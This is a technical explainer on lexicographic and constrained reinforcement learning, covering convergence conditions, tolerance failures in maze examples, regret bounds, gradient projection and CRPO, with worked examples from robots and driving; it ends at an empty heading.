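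### The convergence theorem

Skalse and colleagues proved that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

1. There are finitely many states and actions.
2. All rewards are bounded.
3. Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy reaches a terminal state with probability one.
4. For every state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.
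5. The tolerance satisfies $0<\tau<\min_{i,s,a\ne a'}|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a')|$, where $q_i$ is the true Q-function.

The same theorem covers SARSA, which updates its estimates using the value of the agent's actual next action instead of the best one, and Expected SARSA, which uses the average value over the agent's possible next actions. A separate theorem covers Double Q-learning, which keeps two tables per objective.

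The proof handles one objective at a time. The first table is updated as in ordinary Q-learning. Once it is accurate enough, the set of surviving actions stops changing, and the second table's updates then amount to ordinary Q-learning in a smaller problem. The algorithm therefore learns in stages, even though it updates all the tables together.

The fourth condition requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones. A learning rate of $1/n$ at the $n$th visit satisfies it, but a constant rate of 0.1, though common in practice, does not. If the robot also explores with probability $1/n$ on its $n$th visit to the loading bay, it makes about 14 exploratory choices in a million visits, and it goes down the centre aisle in three or four of them. The number of such choices keeps growing even as their share of all choices falls to zero.

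### Ties and the size of the tolerance

Read literally, the fifth condition defeats the purpose of the theorem. If any two actions in any state have exactly the same value on any objective, the minimum is zero and no positive tolerance is below it, so the theorem would apply only to problems without exact ties. Each state then has a single best action on the first objective, and the second objective never affects the choice.

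The supplement to the paper repeats the condition in the same form, but its proof only requires that the tolerance $\tau$ eventually keep exactly the actions that truly tie for best. The supplement's discussion of tolerances also explicitly includes the case of two actions with equal values. The condition must therefore mean that $\tau$ is below the smallest *non-zero* gap, which is enough for the proof. The estimates of tied actions then eventually differ by less than $\tau$, so the agent keeps them, while the estimates of the others eventually differ from the best by more than $\tau$, so it drops them.

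Ties are also why the tolerance must be above zero, although the algorithm of Gábor and colleagues uses none. Suppose two routes have the same discounted cost of 0.09 at $\gamma=0.9$. The first incurs all of it at once, while the second incurs 0.01 per step forever, starting with the second step. If value iteration starts from zero, its estimate for the second route after $n$ rounds is $0.09\,(1-0.9^n)$, which is always below 0.09. With no tolerance, the agent therefore always rules out the first route, however much reward it earns. Gábor and colleagues argue for convergence because the set of best actions eventually stops changing. Here the set does stop changing, but it is missing the action that starts the first route. A tolerance of 0.001 keeps both routes from round 43 onward.

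Shrinking the tolerance towards zero during training can bring the problem back. Skalse and colleagues point out that the tolerance has to shrink more slowly than the estimates converge. In the example, the gap between the routes falls by a tenth each round, so a tolerance that halved each round would soon be too small.

A designer who doesn't know the smallest non-zero gap can still rely on a weaker result. For any $\tau>0$, if the first four conditions hold, the policy eventually falls short of the lexicographic optimum by at most

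$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

on each of the first two objectives. At the loading bay, with $\tau=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this allows up to 0.1 in extra cost, which would double the cost of waiting. At $\gamma=0.99$ it allows a whole extra collision. The result doesn't rule out a policy that keeps oscillating, and it gives no protection to a third objective. A looser filter can admit an action that is about as good on the second objective but arbitrarily bad on the third.

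The supplement only sketches the proof, and one step relies on the claim that the tolerance doesn't affect how the first table learns. This is true of Q-learning, whose update always uses the safest next action. SARSA's update instead uses the next action the agent takes, which depends on the tolerance, so the guarantee looks less secure for SARSA.

### Why fixed thresholds are harder

A designer with a cost limit might try the same method with a different filter, keeping every action whose expected cost is within the limit and choosing among those by reward. Tercan and Prabhu call this family of methods thresholded lexicographic Q-learning.

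This filter can fail because the limit applies to the whole trip, while a Q-function estimates only what comes after the current state. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the robot has used 0.15 of it when it reaches the last aisle. Going carefully would add 0.05 and going fast would add 0.1. Both are below 0.2, so the filter keeps both and the robot goes fast, for a total of 0.25. If the robot had used only 0.05 before the aisle, going fast would have been correct. The right action depends on how much of the limit is left, and the state doesn't include that. The Bellman equation computes the value of a state from the best action there and the values of the states that follow, so it no longer holds when the best action also depends on the past. Tercan and Prabhu credit Vamplew and colleagues with demonstrating this failure in 2011.

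Gábor and colleagues had already noticed that a clipped value has no natural fixed-point equation. They replaced it with a lower bound that clips the value at every step instead of once at the end. Any policy that reaches the threshold according to the bound does reach it, but the bound can also fall below the threshold for a policy that reaches it. Suppose Leibniz's ass needs 10 units of food, and one action leads to 20 units half the time and nothing otherwise. Ignoring discounting, the average is 10, which is enough. Clipping before averaging turns the 20 into 10 and lowers the average to 5, so the action appears to fail.

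### A maze with no workable tolerance

Tercan and Prabhu found a second kind of failure, which affects tolerances as well as thresholds. It occurs when the first objective is to reach a goal and the second is unrelated to reaching it.

In a small example maze, the goal is two squares straight ahead of the start, with a penalty square in between. The first objective gives a reward of $R$ for reaching the goal and nothing elsewhere. Crossing the penalty square lowers the second objective by 5, and walking around it takes four steps instead of two. The desired policy is to walk around the penalty square to the goal.

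With a fixed threshold of $R$ and any discounting, only the final step into the goal meets the threshold. At every earlier step the agent maximises the first objective alone, so it takes the direct route through the penalty square. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold because the agent could still reach the goal later, so nothing makes it actually go there.

A tolerance has to satisfy two requirements at once. At the start, setting off on the detour lowers the first value from $\gamma R$ to $\gamma^3R$, so the tolerance must be at least $R\gamma(1-\gamma^2)$. On the square beside the goal, the agent can also walk into the wall and stay where it is, which lowers the first value from $R$ to $\gamma R$. The tolerance has to be below $R(1-\gamma)$ to exclude this. With $R=1$, the requirements are:

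| Discount factor | At least, to allow the detour | Below, to exclude staying put |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.171 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0197 | 0.01 |

Both are possible only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.62, but designers usually choose values close to 1. At 0.9, any tolerance that allows the detour also allows the agent to stand beside the goal indefinitely, since neither staying nor entering incurs a penalty. This happens because the values in the first table are based on the optimistic assumption that the agent will head for the goal immediately afterwards, so each delay counts as only one step, however many came before it. Replacing the goal reward with a reward of −1 per step doesn't help, because the detour takes two extra steps and each collision with the wall adds only one.

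A taller maze with four rows of penalty squares shows a different problem. The first and last rows carry a penalty of 5, the middle two carry a penalty of 4, and going around any row takes two extra steps. A reasonable policy would avoid the higher-penalty rows and cross the lower-penalty ones. But because of discounting, a detour near the goal lowers the first value more than the same detour earlier. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=1$, going around the last row lowers it by 0.171, while going around the row before it lowers it by 0.139. Any tolerance that allows the detour around the last row therefore also allows the one before it. Fixed thresholds fail in the opposite direction, because a threshold low enough to permit a detour at the start permits every later detour.

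Lexicographic Q-learning avoids these failures only by requiring a tolerance so small that the order is effectively strict. In the small maze, a strict order with discounting sends the agent through the penalty square, because discounting makes the agent try to reach the goal as soon as possible, even if the designer only wanted it to get there eventually.

### Attempted repairs

Tercan and Prabhu tried several repairs. They switched to SARSA so that the first table would learn from the agent's actual behaviour, but this made the policy oscillate constantly. SARSA's convergence proof requires the agent eventually to pick the action with the highest value, and they attribute the oscillation to the thresholded agent often picking another by design. They also tried setting a threshold for the second objective and returning to the first objective to break ties, but this method was very sensitive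 to both thresholds.

"Informed targets" worked better. The update for the first table uses the next action that the agent would really choose:

$$Q_1(s,a)\ \text{moves towards}\ r_1+\gamma\,Q_1(s',a^*),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'\ \text{acceptable in}\ s'}Q_2(s',a').$$

This removes the optimism but introduces a cycle. While the agent enters the goal promptly, staying put for one step looks acceptable, so the agent may choose to stay. The estimated value of staying then decays until it falls below the threshold, the agent enters the goal promptly again, and the cycle restarts. Adding a buffer stops the policy from oscillating, but the resulting policy depends on the initial estimates. The method also handles only two objectives and doesn't solve the taller maze.

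The most reliable fix adds the remaining budget to the state. In one example, a driver crosses the country with a fixed budget for tolls and enjoys some destinations more than others. The state becomes the current city and the money left, $c$. On arrival, the reward is the driver's enjoyment of the destination if $c\ge0$, and otherwise a penalty of $\lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. This is an ordinary single-reward problem, so standard convergence proofs apply. But the state space is much larger, and until the agent learns to stay within budget, every arrival it has experienced has brought a penalty, so it may learn to avoid arriving. With several ranked constraints, the agent must also learn which ones it can satisfy together, and it is hard to tell an impossible combination from one that is slow to learn.

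Tercan and Prabhu prove that the new reward ranks individual trips in the right order, but this doesn't guarantee that it ranks policies correctly when tolls are random. With $\lambda=1$, a plan that earns 10 with probability 99% and overspends by 20 with probability 1% scores 9.7 on average, which beats a plan that always stays within budget and earns 9. The new reward therefore still trades one objective against the other, at a rate set by $\lambda$. Their main proposal is a policy-gradient method, which avoids learning an optimal value function.

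### How fast can an agent learn the order?

The convergence theorem covers only the limit, so it doesn't bound the excess harm an agent does while learning. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) proved the first bound on the regret of a lexicographic learner. Regret is the total amount by which the agent falls short of the lexicographically optimal policy over training. When the first objective is minus the cost, regret measures that excess harm.

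The assumptions are that each episode lasts $H$ steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the MDP is linear, meaning that its rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features of the state and action. Any finite MDP is linear if each state–action pair gets its own feature, but then $d$ is the number of pairs.

They also assume a limit on how steeply the objectives trade off. If $a^*$ is the lexicographically best action in a state, then for every other action $a$ and every objective $i$,

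$$Q_i(a)-Q_i(a^*)\ \le\ \lambda\max_{j<i}\big[Q_j(a^*)-Q_j(a)\big].$$

Losing one unit on a higher objective can therefore gain at most $\lambda$ units on a lower one. In the earlier three-action workshop, with rewards rescaled to at most 1, being careful instead of idle gains 0.6 in reward and loses 0.1 in safety, so $\lambda=6$. If being careful lost only 0.0001 in safety, $\lambda$ would be 6,000.

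The algorithm uses $\lambda$ to avoid discarding the best action. Suppose three actions have values (5, 5, 5), (1, 5, 5) and (4, 10, 1) on three ranked objectives. The first action is lexicographically best. While the estimates are still rough, the agent can rule out the second action but not the third, because 4 is close to 5. If it then filtered on the second objective with the same margin, it would discard the best action, because 5 is far below 10, and keep one worse on the first and third objectives.

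Xue and colleagues widen the margin for lower objectives. If the current estimation error is $u$, the margin is $2u$ on the first objective and $(2+4\lambda)u$ on the second. In this example $\lambda=5$, so when $u=0.5$ the margins are 1 and 11, and the agent keeps both actions. When $u$ has halved to 0.25, the first margin is 0.5, and the agent discards the third action because it falls short on the first objective. Each round of elimination uses a smaller error than the last, and the agent tries any remaining action whose estimate is too uncertain.

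With high probability, the regret on objective $i$ after $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$(1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{i-1})\,dH^2\sqrt{K},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode thus shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, as in single-objective learning, and the top objective pays no penalty for the presence of the others. With $\lambda=5$, the bound is 6 times larger for the second objective and 31 times larger for the third. If the MDP is only approximately linear, with error $\varepsilon$, the bound gains a term proportional to $\varepsilon dH^2K$, so the average shortfall need not vanish.

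These worst-case figures are large. With 100 states, four actions and 20 steps per episode, $d$ is 400. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for the first objective rules out the agent losing everything in every episode only after 64 million episodes. The bound for the second objective, with $\lambda=5$, needs 2.3 billion episodes to do the same.

The algorithm needs $\lambda$ as an input, and this makes it less different from a weighted sum than it first appears. With two objectives, and with future values that assume optimal play, the assumption rearranges to

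$$\lambda Q_1(a)+Q_2(a)\ \le\ \lambda Q_1(a^*)+Q_2(a^*).$$

The lexicographically best policy is then also optimal for a single reward that weights the first objective by $\lambda$. Setting the margins requires knowing $\lambda$, so a designer who can set them already knows a large enough weight for that single reward. Xue and colleagues leave open whether a comparable bound is possible without the assumption.

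## How can a policy improve reward without losing safety?

Policy-gradient methods adjust one set of parameters rather than filtering a list of actions, and a step that raises reward can undo earlier gains in safety. Skalse and colleagues penalize any loss of safety. Tercan and Prabhu instead turn the reward gradient away from directions that would make the policy less safe.

### Recording the level reached

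Write $K_1(\theta)$ for minus the expected cost of the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $K_2(\theta)$ for its return. The method of Skalse and colleagues first maximises $K_1$ alone and records the level it reaches, $k_1$. It then solves

$$\max_\theta K_2(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad K_1(\theta)\ge k_1-\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the small, shrinking tolerance that preserves Slater's condition. Each further objective adds one more constraint of the same kind.

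The Lagrangian is

$$L_2(\theta,\lambda)=K_2(\theta)+\lambda\,\big(K_1(\theta)-k_1+\tau\big),$$

and the method updates the policy and the multiplier by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta_2\big(\nabla K_2(\theta)+\lambda\nabla K_1(\theta)\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(k_1-\tau-K_1(\theta))\big).$$

Here $\beta_2$ and $\eta$ are step sizes, and the agent estimates every $K$ from its own experience. For the workshop robot, the first stage ends with a policy of always idling, so $k_1=0$. With $\tau=0.01$, a policy with a cost of 0.05 raises the multiplier by $0.04\eta$, and one with a cost of 0.002 lowers it by $0.008\eta$. Within this tolerance, the robot does best by being careful 10% of the time and idling otherwise, which gives a reward of 0.6. As the tolerance shrinks, the robot returns to idling, as the strict order requires.

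The constraint is set at the level the first stage reached, which may not be the best attainable. If the first stage had stalled at the always-careful policy, the second stage would allow a cost of 0.1 for the rest of training.

### Running the stages at once

Skalse and colleagues run the stages together, using the separate step sizes described earlier. Running them one after another would also give the right answer, but they expect it to be slow when many different policies tie on the higher objective. The critics, which estimate the value functions, have the largest step size, followed by the safety step $\beta_1$, the reward step $\beta_2$, and the multiplier's step $\eta$. The ratio of each slower rate to a faster one must tend to zero. As in lexicographic Q-learning, each rate must sum to infinity, and its squares must have a finite sum. The tolerance must also shrink faster than the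 slowest policy step.

The proof uses a standard argument about separated timescales. The slow quantities barely move while the fast ones converge, so the analysis can treat the slow ones as fixed. In the limit, each reward step therefore starts from a policy that has already recovered its safety level.

Long before the limit, the picture is different. With two objectives, the combined update is

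$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+(\beta_1+\lambda\beta_2)\nabla K_1(\theta)+\beta_2\nabla K_2(\theta).$$

This is a weighted sum of the two gradients, with a weight of $\beta_1/\beta_2+\lambda$ on safety relative to reward. With the earlier rates, $t^{-0.6}$ for safety and $t^{-0.9}$ for reward, $\beta_1/\beta_2$ is $t^{0.3}$. In the weighted-sum table, fast is the best choice at weights below 10, careful from 10 to 60, and idle above 60. If the multiplier $\lambda$ stayed at zero, the robot would be pushed towards fast for about the first 2,150 updates, then towards careful until about update 850,000, and then towards idle.

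The multiplier rises too slowly to help much. With $\eta=1/t$ and a constant excess cost of 0.1, it increases by only about 1.4 in a million updates. Rescaling the cost would speed this up, but then the designer is choosing a weight again.

Adding objectives weakens the separation between learning rates. For rates of the form $t^{-p}$, the conditions on the sums require $p$ to be above ½ and at most 1. With five objectives, the exponents of 11 ordered rates for the policy and multiplier steps must fit in that range. If the exponents are evenly spaced, the policy steps for neighbouring objectives differ by a factor of only about four after a million updates.

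Skalse and colleagues compared the simultaneous version with one that optimises the objectives in turn, on a cart-balancing task described below. The two versions had similar costs, and the choice between them had only a modest effect on performance.

### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem extends convergence results for single-objective algorithms to ranked objectives. It assumes bounded rewards, action probabilities that are twice continuously differentiable in $\theta$, critics that converge when the policy is fixed, and the same form of objective function at every rank. If the underlying algorithm reaches a local or global optimum for one objective, up to some error, the lexicographic version reaches the same kind of lexicographic optimum for any number of objectives, also up to some error.

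Skalse and colleagues apply this to two common algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is the policy gradient described earlier, with a critic supplying the advantages. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also penalises each update for moving far from the previous policy. The conditions differ:

| | A2C: local optimum | PPO: global optimum |
|---|---|---|
| States | Finite | A closed, bounded set |
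| Actions | Finite | Finite |
| Policy | Smooth in its parameters | Softmax over a two-layer network |
| Critic | Linear in independent features | Two-layer network that can represent every policy's true Q-function |
| Coverage | Every policy can get from any state to any other | No policy concentrates its visits too narrowly |

For PPO, the error approaches zero as network width goes to infinity, provided the penalty weight is above 1. For A2C, the error depends on how well the features represent the value functions.

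A local guarantee is weak for safety, because a policy can collide frequently even when no small change to it would reduce harm. The representation error also matters more when meeting the safety constraint sacrifices a lot of reward, because the Lagrange multipliers are then large and the bound multiplies the error by their size. If the reward and safety signals are at most 1 per step, $\gamma=0.99$, the multiplier is 10 and the network can match any policy to within 0.001, the bound allows a loss of about 1, out of a maximum return of 100.

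Shrinking the tolerance $\tau$ toward zero can make the multiplier grow without bound. For the earlier robot with a continuous speed $v$, reward $10v$ and collision chance $0.5v^2$, the optimal multiplier is $10/\sqrt{2\tau}$, which is 100 at $\tau=0.005$ and 1,000 at $\tau=0.00005$. The proof assumes that the multipliers converge, so it does not cover this case.

Another step in the proof relies on the claim that if no objective has a false peak, meaning a local maximum that is not global, then no weighted sum of them has one either. This isn't true in general. For example, $2x+\sin x$ always rises and $-1.9x$ always falls, so neither has a peak, but their sum, $0.1x+\sin x$, has a false one about every 6.3 units. The proof can avoid this claim if the objectives share a discount factor. The weighted sum is then the return for a single bounded reward, $r_2+\lambda r_1$, so a single-objective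 theorem that covers every bounded reward also covers the sum.

The experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions. In two of the three safety environments, the networks had two hidden layers, with 24 neurons per layer in one environment and 512 in the other, so the critics were neither linear nor infinitely wide. The third used networks with no hidden layers, which is closer to the A2C conditions. All three used the Adam optimiser with a reported learning rate of 0.001 or 0.01. A constant rate violates the condition on the sum of squared learning rates, and Adam rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, so shrinking the whole gradient on a schedule does little to shrink the steps. The experiments therefore test the algorithm's general design, and the theorem doesn't predict their results.

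### Turning the gradient instead

Tercan and Prabhu's lexicographic projection algorithm uses fixed thresholds and no multipliers. At each step, it finds the most important objective still below its threshold and computes that objective's gradient, $g$. If every threshold is met, $g$ is the gradient of the least important objective. The algorithm then adjusts $g$ so that a step along it should not reduce any more important objective.

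For one satisfied objective with gradient $a$, a small enough step in any direction within 90° of $a$ does no harm to first order. The allowed directions form a half-space, and an earlier method by Uchibe and Doya projected onto it. But a real step has a definite length, and a direction at exactly 90° runs along the edge of what is safe. If the objective curves downwards, any step that way reduces it. Tercan and Prabhu therefore use a narrower cone, which contains only the directions within $90^\circ-\Delta$ of $a$. If $g$ lies outside the cone at an angle $\varphi$ to $a$, the nearest vector inside it is

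$$g^p=\frac{\cos\Delta\,\sin(\Delta+\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\left(g+\frac{\|g\|}{\|a\|}\,(\sin\varphi\tan\Delta-\cos\varphi)\,a\right).$$

Suppose a policy has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, both currently zero. Its safety score is $x-y^2/2$, which exactly meets a threshold of zero, and its reward is $-3x+4y$. The gradients are $a=(1,0)$ for safety and $g=(-3,4)$ for reward, about 127° apart. With $\Delta=10^\circ$, the projected gradient is $(0.59,\ 3.37)$. A step of size 0.1 gives:

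| Direction followed | Change in $(x,y)$ | Change in safety | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient | (−0.30, 0.40) | −0.38 | +2.50 |
| Half-space projection | (0, 0.40) | −0.08 | +1.60 |
| Cone projection, 10° | (0.06, 0.34) | +0.003 | +1.17 |

The cone gives up about a quarter of the reward gained by the half-space projection, and in return safety does not fall. This works only for small steps. The proof of Tercan and Prabhu gives a safe step size of

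$$\frac{2\sin\Delta\,\|a\|}{L\,\sin(\Delta+\varphi)\,\|g\|},$$

where $L$ bounds the curvature. Here $L=1$ and the bound is about 0.102. At $\Delta=0$ the bound is zero. At the other extreme, once $\Delta$ exceeds about 53°, no direction in the cone improves reward and the algorithm stops.

The convergence result assumes that every objective is concave and smooth and that the steps are small enough. Under these assumptions, objectives that are already satisfied never fall, and the current one rises at every step until it reaches its optimum or no sufficiently safe direction remains. The result is only a guide to what happens in training, because a policy's return is generally not concave in the weights of a neural network and the agent has to estimate the gradients from noisy samples.

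The projection can also be too restrictive. Suppose the robot's cost limit is 0.2 and its policy has a cost of only 0.1 when reward training starts. If cost may never rise, the robot can do no better than the always-careful policy, which earns a reward of 6, although the limit allows 7. Tercan and Prabhu add an "active constraints" heuristic, which ignores an objective while it is well above its threshold.

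They tested both versions on two simple functions of two variables, with a threshold of −0.5 on the first. Without the heuristic, the first function ended at −0.450 and the second at −0.580. With the heuristic, the final values were −0.496 and −0.554, but the path zigzagged as the algorithm kept overshooting the threshold and correcting. Both runs fell well short of the best attainable value of the second function, which is about −0.44 for the functions as printed.

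### Mazes and a tree of fruit

Tercan and Prabhu then combined the projection with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that updates after each complete episode. They tested it on two maze tasks of kinds on which thresholded Q-learning fails. In the first, the agent's first priority was to avoid penalty squares and its second was to minimise time. Seven of ten training runs found a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of 100 episodes. In the second, the agent's first priority was to reach the goal and its second was to avoid penalties. Four of ten runs succeeded after 4,000 episodes.

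In a successful run of the second task, the agent reached the goal slightly less often while it was learning to avoid penalties. Tercan and Prabhu think it was trying out policies that did nothing. Performance on the already satisfied objective therefore fell for a time, which the projection is supposed to prevent.

The third test was a binary tree of depth five, with a fruit at each of its 32 leaves and six nutrients to rank. The projection found the desired fruit with a suitable $\Delta$, but the half-space version and thresholded Q-learning failed. The result was sensitive to $\Delta$, and the published averages cover only three runs. In the maze tests, the policies used a softmax temperature of 10 to keep their actions random, because the agent starts learning a lower objective only after satisfying the higher ones.

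### The 2022 experiments

Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms on three tasks with one reward and one cost. The algorithms were LA2C and LPPO, which are lexicographic versions of A2C and PPO, and LDQN, a neural-network version of lexicographic Q-learning. The comparison included three constrained methods. RCPO uses a multiplier to keep the expected cost below a limit, AproPO is designed to keep both reward and cost within chosen ranges, and a value-at-risk method limits the probability of a high cost. Each algorithm ran ten times per task.

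| Task | Safety result | Most reward |
|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | All fairly safe except the value-at-risk method | LDQN, among the safer methods |
| GridNav | LDQN safest, AproPO poor, the others similar | LA2C and LPPO |
| Intersection | All about as costly as a random agent | LA2C and RCPO, among the constrained methods |

In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a cart, earns more the higher the pole is, and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. The constrained methods had a cost limit of 10. LDQN roughly matched the reward of unconstrained algorithms, though plots of its behaviour show it sometimes leaving the safe region. RCPO and AproPO earned the next most. LA2C and LPPO kept cost lower but earned the least of the safer methods. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent can earn high reward in this task without ever leaving the safe region, so LA2C and LPPO fell short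 of the lexicographic optimum on reward, the second objective.

GridNav is a grid with a goal and unsafe squares, in which a random push moves the agent one time in ten. LDQN was the safest method, but it mostly stayed near the start and earned no reward. LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward and were about as safe as RCPO and the value-at-risk method. A strict order that puts safety first still ranks LDQN highest, so preferring LA2C means accepting some trade-off between safety and reward.

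The comparisons are also uneven, as the paper acknowledges. The constrained methods were designed to keep cost within a limit, while the lexicographic methods were designed to minimise it, so the lower costs of the lexicographic methods don't show that they are better at their task.

In a smaller test on random problems with 256 or 512 states, the algorithms' learning time grew less than proportionally with the number of reward signals. In another, on CartSafe, LDQN's performance changed gradually as its tolerance varied from 0 to 1, which is reassuring for designers who can't calculate the right tolerance.

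### When safety training fails

In Intersection, the agent drives a car through dense traffic and receives a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each collision. No algorithm became appreciably safer than a random agent, but they all learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues say that the lexicographic algorithms "fail gracefully" because they still improve the second objective if the first is too difficult.

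Training for reward can still be worthwhile when no policy can reduce collisions. Suppose a car collides on half its trips whatever it does, and training raises the share of trips on which it arrives from 10% to 50%. Collisions per arrival then fall from five to one. In a simulator, continuing to train also harms nobody and may teach the agent skills that later help it drive safely.

A safety engineer would probably want training to stop anyway. The first objective can stall because the environment allows nothing safer or because the algorithm has failed to learn, and the method responds the same way in both cases. Failure to learn seems much more likely here, since a car can usually be driven with fewer collisions than random driving causes. This failure carries over to the second stage, because the constraint is set at the recorded level $k_1$ and only prevents the car from becoming more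 dangerous than it was after the first stage.

Rising reward can also hide the failure. The reward curve shows that the agent is learning, and a car that reaches its destination more often can look more ready for use. An engineer could guard against this by setting an absolute limit on cost and checking it before reward training begins. Tercan and Prabhu's projection algorithm has this check built in. It ignores the other objectives while the first is below its threshold, so in Intersection it would have kept training to reduce collisions and never moved on to reward. This wastes computation if the threshold is unattainable, but it makes the failure obvious.

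### Tests since 2025

In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared LPPO and the projection algorithm with a new method in a two-dimensional navigation task. The agent had to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. Over ten runs of a million steps, LPPO and the projection algorithm both earned more reward for reaching the goal than the new method did, but failed to avoid the obstacle. With a second goal added, the projection algorithm got stuck on the first goal and LPPO still hit the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues attribute the projection algorithm's failure to the difficulty of setting thresholds, and LPPO's to its sensitivity to the multiplier settings.

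Their own method projects the update direction onto half-spaces. Projecting onto several in turn can leave a direction that falls outside an earlier one, so they use Dykstra's algorithm, which repeats the projections with corrections until it finds the nearest direction that lies in all of them. With one goal, this took about 0.9 milliseconds per update, compared with 18 to 27 for general-purpose solvers. The speed advantage disappeared at around 100 goals.

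The larger change is that the method picks a rank at random at each update and improves that objective while protecting those above it. With three objectives, a third of the updates therefore go to the top one alone throughout training. The agent completed every objective in the right order with this step, whereas without it the agent spent its early training near the lower-priority goal, learned little about the dangerous areas, and ended up favouring the wrong goal. This suggests that safety needs continued training after reward training begins, even when a projection is supposed to protect it.

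The convergence theorem of Qiu and colleagues is less convincing. It requires a step size of at most $2g_i^\top d/(L_i\|d\|^2)$ for every objective $i$, where $d$ is the projected direction. But whenever a half-space projection changes the gradient, $d$ lies on the edge of at least one half-space, where $g_i^\top d=0$, so the largest permitted step is zero, as in the worked example at $\Delta=0$. The navigation results are encouraging, but they come from one small environment, and the results for the two older methods depend on how well the experimenters tuned them.

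The closest recent comparison for driving uses a value-based method. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) trained cars to cross intersections without traffic signals in the CARLA simulator. They ranked safety first, then risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Their agent estimates the whole distribution of returns for each objective and discards actions that are worse by more than a tolerance. They trained each version three times and tested it on unfamiliar intersections, alongside a standard agent trained on a weighted sum of the same rewards.

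| Traffic density | Collisions, weighted sum | Collisions, order in choice only | Collisions, order also in training | Success, weighted sum | Success, order in choice only | Success, order also in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 13.6% | 17.5% | 73.7% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 0.75 | 47.2% | 27.7% | 31.4% | 51.3% | 64.6% | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 53.8% | 33.5% | 35.3% | 43.4% | 61.2% | 63.7% |

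Unlike in the 2022 Intersection test, the ordered agents had clearly fewer collisions than the baseline, although they still crashed in about a third of trips in the densest traffic. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the version that also uses the order in training as their best. Compared with the version that applies the order only when choosing actions, it succeeded more often in the two denser settings but had a higher average collision rate at all three densities. The latter version therefore did better if collisions are judged first, though some of the differences are small relative to the variation between runs.

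In robotics, *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) applies similar ideas after training. The method leaves the robot's policy unchanged and adjusts the trajectories the policy generates, using gradients that prioritize the more important costs. It then chooses among the candidate trajectories lexicographically. A designer can therefore change the costs or their order without retraining the policy, but the policy itself does not become safer.

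## What if the method checks the constraint at every update?

Projections and multipliers restrict what a reward step can do to safety. A simpler design lets the reward step ignore safety and repairs any damage afterwards. Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, proposed constraint-rectified policy optimisation, which estimates the policy's costs before every update and chooses the update accordingly:

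1. Estimate the Q-functions for reward and for each cost under the current policy, and use them to estimate the policy's expected costs.
2. If any estimated cost exceeds its limit $d_i$ by more than a tolerance $\eta$, take one step to reduce that cost. If several do, pick any one of them.
3. Otherwise, add the current policy to a list of policies that passed the check, and take one step to raise reward.

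After $T$ updates, the algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from the list. It has no multiplier to tune, can start from any policy and works with any standard policy optimiser. But it doesn't rank the constraints, so if no policy can meet them all, it has no rule for which to give up and keeps moving from one violated constraint to another.

The idea comes from convex optimisation. *Algorithms for stochastic optimization with functional or expectation constraints* (Lan and Zhou, 2016) introduced cooperative stochastic approximation, which handles a single constraint. Lan later co-wrote the CRPO paper. *Optimal Convergence for Stochastic Optimization with Multiple Expectation Constraints* (Basu and Nandy, 2019) extended the method to several constraints and closed gaps in the earlier analysis. Basu and Nandy proved that the optimality gap and the constraint violation both shrink like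 $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ steps. These proofs require convex functions, but a policy's return is generally not concave in its parameters, so CRPO needed a different proof.

### A few updates on the workshop robot

Xu and colleagues analyse CRPO with the natural policy gradient, which adjusts the ordinary gradient for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. For the three-action robot, a reward step multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(\alpha\, r(a))$, and a cost step multiplies it by $\exp(-\alpha\, c(a))$. Each step then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the cost limit is 0.2, the tolerance is 0.02, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the estimates are exact.

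| Updates so far | Idle | Careful | Fast | Cost | Reward | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.200 | 5.33 | Raise reward |
| 1 | 18% | 33% | 49% | 0.278 | 6.88 | Reduce cost |
| 2 | 19% | 33% | 48% | 0.273 | 6.81 | Reduce cost |
| 14 | 25% | 40% | 35% | 0.216 | 5.92 | Raise reward |
| 15 | 13% | 38% | 50% | 0.286 | 7.21 | Reduce cost |
| 30 | 19% | 47% | 34% | 0.218 | 6.24 | Raise reward |

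One reward step takes the robot well over the limit, and 13 cost steps bring it back. The reward steps are larger because the rewards are larger numbers than the costs.

The robot idles less with each round, and hardly at all after a few hundred updates. Training then repeats a cycle of one reward step and ten cost steps. Just before each reward step, the robot goes fast about 30% of the time, at a cost just under 0.22. The reward step raises the cost to about 0.25, and the ten cost steps bring it back down.

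The ten-to-one ratio equals the optimal Lagrange multiplier for this problem. To stay near the limit, the robot's reward and cost steps have to cancel out, which happens when cost gets ten times the weight of reward. CRPO therefore reaches the right weight through how often it takes each kind of step, without storing a multiplier. With an optimiser that makes every step the same size, the two kinds of step would roughly alternate.

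### The theorem and its proof

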